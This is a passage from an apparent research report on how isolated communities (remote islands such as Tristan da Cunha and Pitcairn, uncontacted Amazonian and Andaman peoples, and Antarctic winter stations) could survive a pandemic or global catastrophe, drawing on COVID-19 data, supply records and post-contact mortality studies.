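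Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, studied age-adjusted excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier trends predict, in 193 sovereign states in 2020 and 2021. It averaged 65 per 100,000 people in the 48 island states and 194 in the other 145. Among the 39 island states that at some point banned all foreign arrivals or closed completely, those that did so for longer had lower excess mortality (a correlation of −0.62). In the non-island states, the length of closure made no clear difference.

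Among the 19 islands with corruption data, longer border closure was associated with lower mortality, but the estimated effect halved and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for government corruption. Islands with less corrupt governments also tended to have fewer deaths, though the paper's text and results table are inconsistent about whether that association is significant in the same model. Nineteen islands are too few to separate the two factors, which probably go together because an honest and competent government is better able to enforce a closed border.

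Other results do not fit the rule that longer closure saves more lives. The nine island states that never closed completely had the lowest average excess mortality, 28 per 100,000, although several of them, including Iceland and Barbados, used quarantine. The estimate for each of the six states in Oceania with the longest closures is exactly zero, which looks more like a modelling assumption than a count of deaths. The data end in 2021, before Omicron reached most of the islands in the table, so they cannot show how many deaths closure prevented and how many it postponed.

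Boyd and colleagues count the United Kingdom, Indonesia and Singapore as islands, though none is isolated in any ordinary sense, and exclude isolated non-sovereign territories such as Niue and Tokelau. Landlocked Mongolia kept its excess mortality below zero over the two years with a long border closure and quarantine facilities. The sea probably helps mainly by reducing the number of entry points, which makes a border easier to close, but a government still has to close it and bear the consequences. Boyd and colleagues cite earlier work in which island states were more likely than others to try to exclude or eliminate the virus. They also cite a 2025 comparison of rich island states, in which those that tried this tended to have fewer deaths and better economic results than those that only slowed its spread.

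### What if outside suppliers had collapsed

The islands that quarantined in 1918 waited for a milder epidemic, but those that kept COVID-19 out received vaccines that other countries had developed, made and delivered. Pitcairn's first doses travelled 15,000 km by air and sea, and a Royal Navy ship brought the second consignment. The island's early rapid tests came from French Polynesia, and Britain gave residents money to make up for lost tourism. Cargo ships kept calling throughout, so Pitcairn was isolated from outside contact but not from outside supplies.

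A pandemic that destroyed societies elsewhere would close most of the routes by which COVID-19 reached islands. Repatriation flights and cruises would stop, and fear of a much deadlier disease would probably end any debate about reopening. An island that admitted nobody would need no quarantine facility, so the disease could not leak from one. In this respect, the record of 2020 to 2022 may understate how well a fully closed border could work.

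The wait would also be much harder, because no vaccine would be on the way and islanders would have no reliable way to learn when it was safe to let people in. They would soon run out of tests. In March 2020, Guam was the only American-linked island able to test for the virus, and the others had to send samples to Guam or Hawaii. People might also have to leave to find essential goods, and could bring the infection home.

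Tuvalu had trouble repairing essential equipment during the pandemic even while ships were still arriving. When a drought struck in late 2022, the desalination plants on some outer islands had broken down. Hammad and colleagues report that isolation and disrupted supply chains had delayed the repairs. The medical teams that came to help with COVID-19 also had to bring drinking water.

Pitcairn would probably cope better at first. Its residents fish, farm and are used to late supply ships, so Griffiths and colleagues found them less worried about shortages than people who depend on imports. But the 2023 census counted only 31 residents, none under 18 and more than half over 60. Without newcomers, a community that old could die out within a few decades, even if it kept out a pandemic and fed itself.

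## Remote islands' need for imported food, fuel and medicine

The border closures of the COVID-19 pandemic hardly tested how islands would cope without supplies, because cargo ships kept arriving. An island that turned everyone away after a global catastrophe would lose its deliveries too, and its people would have to live on their stores and what they could grow, catch or mend. The evidence on how long they could do so comes from how small islands get their supplies today, from late deliveries, and from a few communities that once went without ships or gave up and left.

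### How Tristan da Cunha lives

Tristan da Cunha, a British territory in the South Atlantic, is a volcanic island about seven miles across. It has no airstrip, and its only village, Edinburgh of the Seven Seas, is 2,810 km from Cape Town. A British government press release of May 2026, *Military conducts daring parachute drop to deliver critical medical support*, gives a population of 221. The conservation body JNCC (2019) reported 235 people, including 19 temporary workers and family members. About 30 pupils aged 5 to 16 attend the school, roughly one resident in seven, so the community is much younger than Pitcairn's.

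Ships carry all of Tristan da Cunha's imported food, fuel, vaccines and vehicles. The fishing vessels *Lance* and *Edinburgh* make about nine sailings a year between them, and the South African research ship *S.A. Agulhas II* makes one, according to *Tristan da Cunha*, a profile by UKOTA, an association of Britain's overseas territories. On average, a ship comes every five weeks, and the voyage takes about a week. The ships have to anchor offshore while smaller craft bring the cargo into a small harbour.

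Ovenstone, the company that runs the *Lance*, also catches and sells the island's lobster. James, in *Ovenstone Agencies Introduces the MFV Lance*, calls the lobster quota a valuable source of income for the community and the ship its lifeline. The freight service and much of the money to pay for it therefore depend on overseas lobster sales. If those sales ended, the islanders would have trouble paying for supplies even if a ship were available.

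Unloading depends on a single crawler crane, which lifts cargo from barges. Green (2026) reports in *SA Agulhas II visitors' activities 2026* that a team spent seven days in October replacing the crane's track chains, wheels and other worn parts to prevent a critical failure. She expects the crane to last "another few years".

Tristan's families grow potatoes and other vegetables on plots three miles from the village. Modern Farmer's *Here's Your Chance to Farm on the Remotest Island on Earth* (2016) reports about 300 cattle and 500 sheep grazing 1,000 acres of land that the island's government described as "poor". The government wanted someone to improve the farming, and its aims included orchards, more produce and healthier livestock. National Geographic's *Hard-Core Locavore* describes a design competition, held for the island's bicentenary in 2016, to find ways to grow fresh produce all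 year.

Labour, fertiliser, seed potatoes and plant disease would probably limit local food production more than land would. By a rough estimate, 221 people eating 2,100 kilocalories a day each would need about 110 tonnes of potatoes a year to supply half their food energy. At a modest yield of 10 tonnes per hectare, that crop would take 11 hectares (about 27 acres). A community that relied so heavily on one crop could lose half its food in a bad season.

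Diesel generators supply the whole village with electricity, and households cook and heat water with bottled gas. Islanders have also tried wind and solar power. A wind turbine installed in 1982 worked briefly before a gale destroyed it. In 2015 contractors built a 6.5-kilowatt solar farm, enough to run two or three electric kettles in full sun. In *Tristan's New Solar Electricity Project gets underway*, Green describes a larger effort in early 2025, when a visiting team of nine replaced the island's five electrical substations. Some of them stayed to fit 42 solar panels to the administration building, and these now power the building and the island's satellite internet. By October 2026 workers were fitting more panels to the hospital roof.

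### The evacuation of 1961

In October 1961 a volcanic vent opened beside the village, and all of the roughly 260 islanders left by sea. They spent two years in Britain, with jobs, shops and hospitals within reach. An advance party went back in April 1963, and about 200 people followed in November, according to the magazine Shipping Today & Yesterday.

Most of the community had lived in an industrial country and still chose the island, which counts against the idea that people stay in such places only because they cannot leave. The evacuation also exposed a weakness that has little to do with imports. Everyone lived in one village, so a single eruption could have ended the community, and ships from elsewhere saved it. The volcano is still active, and after a global catastrophe the islanders would have only their own boats and nobody to take them in.

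### St Kilda and Pitcairn

The people of St Kilda, a group of islands about 60 km west of the Outer Hebrides of Scotland, lived for centuries on seabirds, sheep and small plots of barley and potatoes, though by the twentieth century they also bought goods from the mainland. In May 1930 they petitioned the British government to move them, saying that several men intended to leave to find work and that those left behind could barely do what was necessary to get through another year. On 29 August a naval ship evacuated the last 36 residents.

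When the islanders left St Kilda, the birds and sheep were still there. The community had too few strong adults to work together at launching boats, climbing cliffs for birds and digging the plots. Emigration was a large part of the problem, and after a global catastrophe there would be no mainland jobs to draw young people away. St Kilda is therefore weak evidence that an island cannot live without imports, and better evidence that a community can fail for lack of workers before it runs out of food.

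Pitcairn, whose few residents are mostly elderly, is close to that position now. It also relies on income from visitors. Pitcairn Immigration's *Pitcairn's Economy* estimates that each family sells tourists US$6,000 to US$10,000 worth of goods and services a year, including carvings, honey and lodging in their homes. The supply ship *Silver Supporter* also carries passengers from Mangareva, in French Polynesia. Its operators scheduled 20% more of these sailings for January 2025 to March 2026 than for the previous period, according to Visit Pitcairn's *2025/2026 shipping schedule is now*.

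If Pitcairn closed its harbour, it would lose this income, which Britain replaced during the pandemic. Without that help, the islanders would have to rely on fishing and gardening, and few of them are young enough for the heavier work.

### What would run out first

Medicine would probably run out first, followed roughly by fuel, spare parts and imported staples, with boats and tools lasting longest. Chance could change this order, because a generator can break on the first day with a full fuel tank.

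**Medicine.** In mid-April 2026 the cruise ship *Hondius* stopped at Tristan for three days, and a British passenger stayed on the island. He later fell ill with suspected hantavirus, an infection that people usually catch from rodents, and needed oxygen. In *Misiune de 56 de ore ca să fie parașutat oxigen*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying an interview in *The Telegraph*, reports that a British army commander learned of the case on a Thursday. The island's oxygen would run out the following Monday or Tuesday, and a ship would need at least a week to arrive.

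Six paratroopers and two military clinicians jumped onto the island 56 hours after the call, in winds close to the limit for a drop, while an aircraft dropped oxygen and equipment. By then, the island's two-person medical team was exhausted. MercoPress' *Falklands, HMS Medway delivered medical support to Tristan da Cunha* (2026) reports that HMS *Medway*, a naval patrol ship based in the Falkland Islands, later made an 18-day round trip to bring more medical support and collect the parachutists.

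One seriously ill patient had nearly used up the island's oxygen. Without such supplies, some patients would die, but the community would survive unless many people fell ill at once. Residents who need daily medicine would be at risk within weeks or months, depending on how much they had stored. Teeth and eyesight would deteriorate over years without the visiting specialists, who held more than 180 dental appointments in October 2026 and a similar number of eye appointments.

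Childbirth matters more for long-term survival. Expectant mothers normally travel to Cape Town, so without ships every birth would happen on the island, with at most two medical staff and dwindling supplies. Some mothers and babies who would survive today would die. But Tristan's people had children there for generations before modern hospitals, so the extra deaths would slow the community's growth more than stop it.

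Vaccines are another import that islanders cannot replace. In April 2021 the Royal Air Force and Royal Navy brought Tristan enough COVID-19 vaccine for its adults, keeping the doses between 2 and 8°C by air and sea. The island had no confirmed cases at the time, according to *Royal Navy and RAF combine efforts to deliver vaccines*.

Palmerston, an atoll in the Cook Islands with no airport, receives a cargo ship about every four months. When its main diesel generator failed in 2025, fishermen used portable generators to keep several tonnes of parrotfish frozen, and islanders feared that the fuel would run out before the next ship (RNZ, 2025). An island supplied this rarely must hold at least four months of ordinary supplies, but it may have little left for an emergency that raises demand. The minimum for Tristan is about five weeks, although its reserves may be larger.

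Fuel can also become scarce without any disaster near the island. St Helena, about 2,400 km north of Tristan, dropped a plan for 12 cargo sailings in 2026 after conflict around the Strait of Hormuz raised the price of marine fuel, according to St Helena Government's *MACS and SHG announce temporary change to shipping schedule*. Cargo ships continued to serve the island.

Solar power can make a fuel store last much longer. Ledua (2026), in *Niue solar project cuts diesel use, saves millions in fuel costs*, reports that a new solar and battery system on Niue, a Pacific island state, has cut the running time of its diesel generators from all day to two or three hours. If the generators burn the same amount per hour as before, a month's diesel would now last eight months to a year. On Tristan, running out of bottled gas would still be a problem, because households would have to cook their potatoes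 with wood or some of the electricity.

Palmerston's generator had long needed repairs that local staff could not do, according to Etches (2025), in *Palmerston Island in the Cook Islands facing critical power shortage*. The atoll's solar power station could not meet demand alone, so residents had to ration electricity. A mechanic failed to get a place on two successive ships, and the next one was also full. With four months between ships, that meant a wait of about a year from the first missed sailing, even though the outside world was working normally.

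Solar systems have similar weaknesses. On Ragged Island in the Bahamas, a US$5.5 million renewable energy system went offline after its inverters and controller failed, and the island returned to diesel (The Tribune, *Ragged Island back to diesel after $5.5m solar system fail*, 2026). Inverters convert the current from solar panels into the kind household appliances use. An islander might rig a panel directly to a battery and a few lamps, but could hardly build a new inverter. Batteries wear out too. Solar power therefore makes an island less dependent on fuel deliveries and more dependent on electronics, which need replacing less often but are much harder to improvise.

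Backup equipment can cover a temporary loss of power. In February 2008 a fire on Tristan destroyed the fish factory and the island's main generator, but islanders connected a standby generator the same day, according to the website Peaceful Societies. The wind happened to be blowing away from the large diesel tanks beside the factory. Had the tanks burned too, one fire would have destroyed both the island's main generator and its fuel.

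**Imported staples.** Flour, rice, sugar and cooking oil would run out over weeks or months, and sooner if people hoarded them. Tristan's shop already rations some goods by household. The severity of the loss would depend on local food. Tristan's people could eat more potatoes, mutton, beef and fish. On an atoll, where thin coral soils support few crops, people would rely heavily on fish and coconuts. A drought like Tuvalu's in 2022 could reduce both the harvest and the drinking water there.

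**Boats and tools** would last longest. Motor boats would run out of fuel, but islanders could still row or sail those with sound hulls. A steel spade or knife can last for decades. Nets, hooks, rope, fencing wire and roofing would wear out sooner, and small islands with little timber and no ore could not replace them all. The decline would be slow enough for people to learn to make substitutes if somebody remembered how. Some of those skills survive on Tristan, where islanders carded and spun wool for visitors in October 2026.

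### How far islanders could adapt

Nearly everything in a modern island's daily life, from the light switch to the hospital, suggests dependence on the outside world, though islanders also show resilience in what they already do without much outside help and in what their grandparents did. Tristan is both dependent and resilient. In Isle of Man Today's *I come from the most remote inhabited island in the world*, an islander calls the community largely self-sufficient but adds that its people "cannot completely survive without help from the outside world unless we absolutely have to."

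A small community on Tristan da Cunha seems to have lasted about ten years with few deliveries or none. A visiting naval survey ship recorded 86 people there in 1873, in 15 families. After years of hardship and an especially difficult winter in 1906, the British government offered to evacuate the island, but the islanders met and refused. No ship was then reported to have called from 1909 until 1919, when HMS *Yarmouth* stopped to tell them how the First World War had ended, according to an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Tristan da Cunha*. An encyclopedia entry is weak evidence for such a striking claim, and a passing sailing ship might have gone unrecorded. No other case here lasted nearly as long.

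The islanders of 1909 were better placed to live without supply ships than their descendants are, because they had no diesel machines, cooked without bottled gas and had never had a hospital. Today's population is more than twice that of 1873 and depends on ships for its housing, fishing and medical care. Changing from one way of life to the other would be harder than living in either. Families would have to plant more ground, choose correctly which animals to slaughter and find a new cooking fuel before supplies ran out.

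Tristan's social habits would help with the change. Schonfeld's *How one woman made a life on Tristan da Cunha* describes residents sharing work, food and daily tasks. Every child receives two lambs at birth and has to rear them, so most adults have kept livestock since childhood. Peaceful Societies reports that quarrels are rare and that losing one's temper in a quarrel damages a person's reputation for life. The islanders could probably ration seed potatoes or the last of the antibiotics without violence, although nobody has tested these customs under a shortage that severe.

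The timing of the last delivery would also matter. Islanders who lost contact just after the harvest, with full fuel tanks, would have most of a year to adjust. If the ships stopped at the end of winter, when families had eaten most of the previous crop, they would face their worst shortage first and might have to eat their seed potatoes.

### Closing a harbour and living without one

A small island can cut off outside contact fairly easily. Tristan's government can refuse a ship permission to land, and rough seas often prevent landings anyway. American Samoa sealed itself off within days in 1918, and most Pacific governments did so in early 2020. Supply isolation is much harder to achieve quickly, because a community needs seed, livestock, tools and practised skills before deliveries stop. All the inhabited islands described here could close their harbours, but they now depend on imported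 fuel.

A century ago some remote communities had both kinds of isolation. Since then medical care, refrigeration, satellite internet and regular freight have made life on such islands safer and more comfortable, but they also leave islanders with more to lose if the ships stop. Most people who still live entirely without deliveries avoid outsiders altogether.

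## Uncontacted and voluntarily isolated peoples

Some uncontacted groups are whole peoples, and others are parts of larger ones. They live by hunting, gathering, fishing and farming. Nearly all live in the Amazon, where many probably descend from people who retreated into the forest to escape slavery, massacres and epidemics.

Writers on human extinction are interested in these peoples because of their isolation, but these peoples did not choose to live that way for anyone else's benefit. They have rights to their land and to refuse contact, whether or not their survival makes a difference to the rest of humanity.

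### Counting the groups

The most detailed count, Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (October 2025), lists at least 196 peoples and groups in ten countries. Brazil has 124, Peru 28, Colombia 18, Bolivia 13, Venezuela four, Ecuador three and Paraguay one. Another eight are in Asia and the Pacific: four in Indonesia, two in India and two in West Papua, which Indonesia governs but the survey lists separately. These figures add up to 199, presumably because some peoples cross borders and appear on two countries' lists but are counted once in the published total.

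The researchers could count a group even if no outsider had seen it. They drew on government records, interviews with Indigenous neighbours and anthropologists, and their own visits to the regions. To add a group that was not already widely known, they required either well-tested direct accounts from at least two sources or evidence that the relevant government had verified. That evidence often consists of footprints, abandoned shelters, gardens, traps or pottery. In 1998 Brazil recognised a territory solely for an uncontacted people whom no outsider had yet seen. Photographs of the inhabitants came later, which suggests that such traces can be reliable.

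Survival International also has reports of possible groups in Suriname, French Guiana, Malaysia, Thailand and Papua New Guinea. With these unconfirmed groups, the total could be as high as 225.

Some of the 196 entries are single groups and others are whole peoples. Brazil counts each group that lives apart, even when it probably belongs to the same people as another, so the uncontacted Yanomami have eight entries. Other countries monitor their forests less closely and count peoples. The Mashco Piro of Peru are a single entry, although they live in separate groups across an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica. Survival International kept each country's practice and thinks a consistent count of groups would exceed 196. Groups are the more useful unit for studying extinction, because an infection that reaches one may miss another that speaks the same language.

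Survival International campaigns against contact, and a large number of threatened peoples helps its case. It keeps precise locations secret to protect the groups from missionaries and adventurers, so outsiders cannot check many of the entries. People who want the land benefit from a lower count. In 2007 Alan García, then president of Peru, claimed that environmentalists opposed to oil drilling had invented the uncontacted Amazon native.

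Brazil's official register broadly supports the survey. Superinteressante's *O que sabemos sobre o contato de indígenas awás isolados na Amazônia* reports that Funai, the Indigenous affairs agency, has 114 records of isolated peoples, ten fewer than the survey's figure for the country. Using Funai's number would lower the world total only to 186. Other estimates have been much lower. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (Walker, Kesler and Hill, 2016) refers to at least 50 isolated groups in lowland South America, and Survival International estimated at least 70 peoples worldwide in 2000. Survival International attributes the rise to better monitoring by governments and neighbours, and to loggers and miners who have forced some groups into view.

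### How many people

Nobody has counted the people in these groups, and the survey gives no total. It puts the Mashco Piro, the largest uncontacted people, at about 750. Even if all 196 groups it lists were that large, they would total 147,000 people, and most are far smaller. The Hongana Manyawa of Indonesia have about 500 uncontacted members, and some groups may have only a few survivors.

Walker, Kesler and Hill made rough estimates of the sizes of eight isolated groups in South America by measuring their villages and gardens in satellite images and assuming about nine people per cleared hectare. They estimated about 400 people in one group and fewer than 120 in each of the other seven. Multiplying their published areas by nine gives an average of about 50 people for the seven smaller groups, or about 95 with the large one included.

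If the Mashco Piro and Hongana Manyawa together number 1,250 people and the other 194 entries average 50, the world total is about 11,000. An average of 25 would give about 6,000, and an average of 95 across all the entries would give nearly 19,000. The total is therefore probably around 10,000, though the eight groups are a poor sample. The method can only detect people who clear gardens and may miss small nomadic bands. Some entries outside Brazil cover several groups, which would raise the total.

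According to some press coverage, the half of the groups that Survival International considers most threatened includes tens of thousands of people. That would require at least 20,000 people in about 98 groups, an average of more than 200 per group. Only three of the groups with estimates above are that large, so the figure is very unlikely for half the groups and doubtful even for all the groups combined. *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (Grattan, 2025), the Associated Press report on the survey, gives no head count.

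Even the larger estimates are uncertain. Photographs that emerged in July 2024 showed about 53 Mashco Piro men and boys on a riverbank. CBS News' *Half of uncontacted Indigenous tribes "could be wiped out" in 10 years* reports Survival International's estimate that 100 to 150 people were in the area, including women and children who stayed out of sight.

### Living without imports

Survival International describes the vast majority of uncontacted peoples as nomads who live mostly by hunting and gathering, but Walker, Kesler and Hill write that most isolated Amazonian peoples live in semi-settled villages and clear patches of forest for crops. The difference might affect how they fare in a disaster, because nomads can move away from danger more easily, while gardeners can feed more people in one place. Some groups have switched from one way of life to the other. The Mashco Piro seem to have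 given up gardens under pressure from outsiders, and in summer they build temporary huts on riverbanks, where they fish and collect turtle eggs.

According to the survey, uncontacted peoples are generally healthy. The evidence is indirect, since doctors cannot examine them. It comes mainly from studies of other nomadic peoples, whose health declined after governments or settlers made them settle, and also from what observers can see from a distance.

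Most uncontacted groups have metal tools, which they get by trading with other Indigenous groups, taking them from nearby communities, or finding them abandoned or washed ashore. They are therefore not quite cut off from outside supplies. If the rest of humanity disappeared, new axes and machetes would stop arriving, and people would have to clear gardens with worn blades or return to stone. Their ancestors used stone tools, but it is unclear how many groups still know how to make them. Abandoned towns would contain plenty of metal for anyone willing to risk going there.

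Most "uncontacted" people know about the outside world, although the word suggests otherwise. Some shout warnings to strangers, raid villages or occasionally meet Indigenous neighbours. Others have relatives who left the forest, or grew up hearing stories about massacres. The Hi-Merimã in Brazil appear to meet other uncontacted people regularly. Some Brazilian anthropologists call such peoples refugees in their own land, because avoiding outsiders is often a response to violence.

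These encounters make contact isolation weaker than it looks. An infection can pass from a town to an Indigenous village that trades with it, and from there to a group that has never met a townsperson.

### The Sentinelese

The Sentinelese, the only inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in India's Andaman Islands, are the most isolated people known. Their island is about the size of Manhattan. For at least 140 years they have rejected attempts to contact them, usually warning visitors first and attacking those who come closer.

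The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed almost 230,000 people in 14 countries, and North Sentinel was one of the first places it struck. Two days later an Indian Coast Guard helicopter flew over the island to look for survivors. A man came out onto the beach and aimed an arrow at it, and the crew found no sign that the islanders had suffered harm.

A crew in a helicopter could not have known how many people had lived there before the wave or how many had died. Later encounters show that the community survived, without outside help, a disaster that overwhelmed much better equipped societies, but the survey does not explain how.

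Indian officials tried intermittently to win over the Sentinelese from the 1960s to the late 1990s. The islanders sometimes accepted coconuts, but in 1974 they speared a pig that one expedition had left on the shore and shot a member of its film crew in the thigh. In 2006 they killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore while the men slept. In 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who came back after they had driven him off with arrows. Police arrested another visitor in 2025 after he landed briefly without meeting anyone.

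Isolation may have spared the islanders the losses that neighbouring peoples suffered. When the British colonised the Andamans in the 1850s, there were nearly 7,000 Great Andamanese, and today there are about 50. The Onge, on another island, lost 85% of their population to disease and colonial violence. The Jangil died out.

The comparison between the Sentinelese and other Andaman peoples resembles the one between the two Samoas in 1918, but it is weaker evidence because the Andaman peoples lived on different islands, and settlers took land from some of them as well as infecting them. The Sentinelese depend on every visitor staying away, because one person with an ordinary infection could start an epidemic.

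### Deaths after contact

In 1973 a group of 69 Cinta Larga, an Indigenous people in Brazil, camped across the river from a settlers' town because they were curious about the strangers. Disease killed 38 of them, and the survivors carried it back to their village, where many more died. Ngu Surira, whose husband was among the dead, was left alone with two young sons. She taught herself to hunt, reopened old gardens and raised the boys in the forest for more than two decades. Loggers eventually found them, and the family moved to a village, where her younger son died of influenza. The three were able to feed themselves for a generation, but a mother and two sons could not have sustained a population.

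The table shows losses among other peoples after contact. The first four rows come from *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*, a paper about the COVID-19 pandemic, and the rest come from Survival International.

| People | Period | Share of population lost |
|---|---|---|
| Xokleng of Santa Catarina, Brazil | 1941–43 | 74–82% |
| Nambikwara, Brazil | 1948–56 | 90% |
| Asurini, Brazil | 1953–62 | 82% |
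| Karajá, Brazil | 1940–56 | 75% |
| Suruí Paiter, Brazil | 1980–86 | About 75% |
| Matis, Brazil | The year after contact in the 1970s | Over 50% |

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles accounts of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three quarters of them. The median epidemic struck a population of 180 and killed 32 people, or 18%, within a year. Death rates averaged 25% and ranged from less than 1% to 97%. The true average could be lower or higher, because outbreaks that killed few people or left nobody to describe them may have gone unrecorded.

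Survival International states in its summary that disease typically kills more than 80% of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon. In the main text, it makes the narrower claim that three quarters of the peoples who survived contact lost more than 80% of their population. This is compatible with the lower death rates in single epidemics, because peoples usually went through several. Six epidemics that each killed a quarter of the people, with no births in between, would leave 18% alive.

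Disease was not the only cause. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* reports that about 75% of Indigenous societies in the Brazilian Amazon became extinct, and most of the rest lost over 80% of their people. Walker, Kesler and Hill add that by the time sustained peaceful contact began, these populations had fallen, on average, to less than a fifth of their earlier size. Much of the loss therefore happened before an official expedition or a mission arrived, during years of raids, displacement and occasional infection.

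### Why ordinary infections are so deadly

Measles persists only where there is a steady supply of people who have never had it. In England and Wales, that meant cities of more than about 250,000 people. When it reaches a village of 180, it infects nearly everyone and then dies out. By the time it returns, perhaps decades later, most of those who had become immune may have died of other causes. The villagers then face it with almost no immunity, as some Pacific islanders did when influenza reached them after 1918.

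In a city with regular outbreaks, most people catch diseases like measles in childhood, and immune adults can nurse the sick. In an isolated village, adults and children fall ill together, leaving nobody to hunt, fetch water or look after infants, so people may die of hunger or neglect as well as infection. Researchers have also suggested that low genetic diversity makes Amazonian peoples more vulnerable, but the evidence is limited, and many Amazonian people have normal immune responses to measles and vaccines.

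Death rates have fallen over time. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill estimated a rate of 24% for contacts in 1963 and predicted 10% for a contact in 2015. They also found that epidemics became rarer and less deadly the longer a people had been in contact. The recent estimate is uncertain because their record contains only four epidemics after 2000, two of them hepatitis, which usually kills few of those infected.

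Good medical care can prevent most deaths from contact-related disease if it continues long enough. When missionaries and anthropologists treated a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay in 1978, one person died of such disease. Another group of 35 Ache, who received continual care from a missionary family from 1979, had no such deaths. Missionaries cared for the Yora of Peru for up to six months, but dozens of Yora died within a few weeks after the missionaries went on leave.

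Sydney Possuelo, a Funai official, had doctors, medicines and a helicopter ready when he contacted the Arara people of Brazil in 1981, but people still died. Such failures later led the government to stop seeking contact.

After a global catastrophe no medical team would come, so the older death rates better indicate the harm infected refugees might do to these groups. But infections rarely seem to have spread from one isolated society to another. Among the 117 epidemics, researchers identified only three that clearly reached several societies, all in one region where officials had moved some groups closer together. An epidemic that wiped out one village might therefore never reach the next, though the records are too sparse to rule out slower spread.

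### The ten-year warning

Survival International warns that almost half of all uncontacted groups could be wiped out within ten years. It bases this estimate on its assessment that 89 groups in South America, the Shompen of India's Great Nicobar Island and the Hongana Manyawa face especially severe threats. Loggers threaten nearly 65% of the groups whose risks the researchers could assess, and miners threaten more than 40%. Drug traffickers, ranchers, missionaries and government building projects threaten others.

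The warning describes what could happen if outsiders continue to invade the land. The researchers based it on threats to each territory and did not measure births and deaths. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay that he did not have enough information to endorse the warning, although he thought the world was at a tipping point.

"Wiped out" could also mean several things. A group might die, or its survivors might join a neighbouring village and stop being uncontacted. The Matis fell to 87 people after contact but number about 500 today. *Crash and rebound* reports that surviving Amazonian populations typically grew by about 4% a year within a decade of peaceful contact, fast enough to double in 18 years. One reason is that epidemics usually killed more infants and old people than adults of childbearing age. (Whether a group of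 a few dozen can recover at all is a separate question.)

These recoveries happened while the rest of the world was still functioning, and after the people had lost much of their isolation. A people can therefore survive contact and still become more exposed to the next pandemic.

### Whether outsiders should make contact

Walker, Kesler and Hill argue that leaving isolated groups alone can be more dangerous than contacting them. Seven of the eight groups they studied were small, and they saw no sizable growth in any of them. They recommend contact with groups that are not growing, provided governments can supply doctors, food and protection for years. People they interviewed after contact said they had stayed isolated mainly because they feared extermination and slavery, and that they wanted steel tools and new ideas.

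Survival International quotes people who regret contact, including Wamaxuá Awá, who left the forest in Brazil in 2009 and said he would tell his uncontacted relatives to stay there. Testimony for or against contact comes from people who have already had it, so it cannot settle what those still in the forest want. Their behaviour is more direct evidence, and many drive outsiders away.

The medical case for planned contact is plausible, but it depends on governments keeping up expensive care in remote places for years. The deaths among the Yora show what can happen when care stops. International law also gives Indigenous peoples the right to refuse contact and requires their free, prior and informed consent to any project on their land. Outsiders cannot ask for that consent without making contact. The same objection applies to anyone who might want to study or equip these peoples as insurance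 against extinction. Protecting their land from loggers and miners would help them survive without requiring contact.

Isolated groups sometimes initiate contact. On 16 November 2026, between 15 and 20 uncontacted Awá approached a village of another Indigenous people in the Brazilian state of Maranhão and accepted food. Survival International estimates that only about 100 Awá there remain uncontacted. Villagers thought the children and old people looked very thin, but no doctor has confirmed malnutrition, and nobody yet knows why the group came.

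Funai activated its contingency plan for contact but kept its policy of not seeking contact, according to *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026). The authorities sent medical teams, restricted access to the area, and stressed that a brief approach does not necessarily end a people's isolation (El Pingüino, *Grupo de indígenas awá en aislamiento voluntario sale de la selva*, 2026). The Awá took food back into the forest, and some of them reappeared over the following days.

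## Antarctic stations in winter

Antarctic winter crews have little in common with uncontacted peoples except that hardly anyone visits them. They follow the news by satellite, and nearly all their food and fuel comes by ship or aircraft. Antarctica has no Indigenous population. Its stations exist because governments pay for research there and replace the staff every year or so.

### How many people stay

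The CIA's *Photos of Antarctica*, an archived World Factbook entry, gives a population of about 1,100 in winter and 5,000 in summer, with roughly 1,000 more on ships nearby. It lists about 40 stations as open all year, although its figures for each country add up to 44. China opened another, Qinling, in 2024.

*Antarctica*, a copy of a later edition of the same entry, gives the stations' winter capacity as 1,056 in 2024, compared with 1,036 in 2017. The numbers for each country are identical in both editions and add up to 1,056, so the 2024 figure seems to be the 2017 data with the total corrected. The stations may also hold fewer people than their capacity.

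National programmes publish more recent figures. The U.S. Antarctic Program's *2025-2026 Science Planning Summary* estimated winter populations for 2026 of 188 at McMurdo, 45 at the South Pole and 20 at Palmer. That is 253 people, 38 more than the Factbook's maximum for the United States. A total of around 1,100 is still plausible for the continent, but it could be wrong by a hundred or more.

The largest winter groups live on Ross Island and King George Island, with about 200 people on each. Ross Island has McMurdo and New Zealand's Scott Base, 3 km apart. King George Island, near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, has nine year-round stations run by eight countries. Most other stations hold between 10 and 50 people and are often hundreds of kilometres from the next one.

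### How long winter closes a station

Sea ice, darkness and storms keep ships and most aircraft away from coastal stations. According to the U.S. Antarctic Program's *2024-2025 Science Planning Summary*, winter at McMurdo began on 25 February 2025. The next season's early operations started on 18 August, just under six months later. Other coastal stations go longer before a ship arrives.

Inland, the main obstacle to flights is cold, which thickens aviation fuel and hydraulic fluid. Average monthly temperatures in winter are below −60°C on the high plateau and −10 to −30°C on the coast, according to *Antarctic Facilities Information* by the Council of Managers of National Antarctic Programs. The South Pole station was closed for eight and a half months in 2025, from 15 February to 1 November.

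Concordia, a French-Italian station more than 3,200 metres above sea level, is about 1,100 km from the coast. Twelve people began a nine-month winter there in early 2026, according to Adnkronos' *Isolati a -80°C nel buio totale*. Scott's *Earth's Coldest Temperature in 14 Years Recorded at Antarctica's Concordia Station* reports that no plane can reach them once winter sets in, and that their nearest neighbours are 600 km away at Russia's Vostok station. On 18 July the temperature outside fell to −84.1°C.

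Aircraft occasionally reach other stations in winter. On 31 July 2026 an Airbus from Hobart landed at McMurdo in darkness, at temperatures as low as −43°C, to collect a sick American (Gokce, 2026, *Australian aviation firm carries out rare aeromedical evacuation in Antarctica*). A small ski-plane also took two patients from the South Pole in June 2016. Such flights are rare, but each one could bring in an infection.

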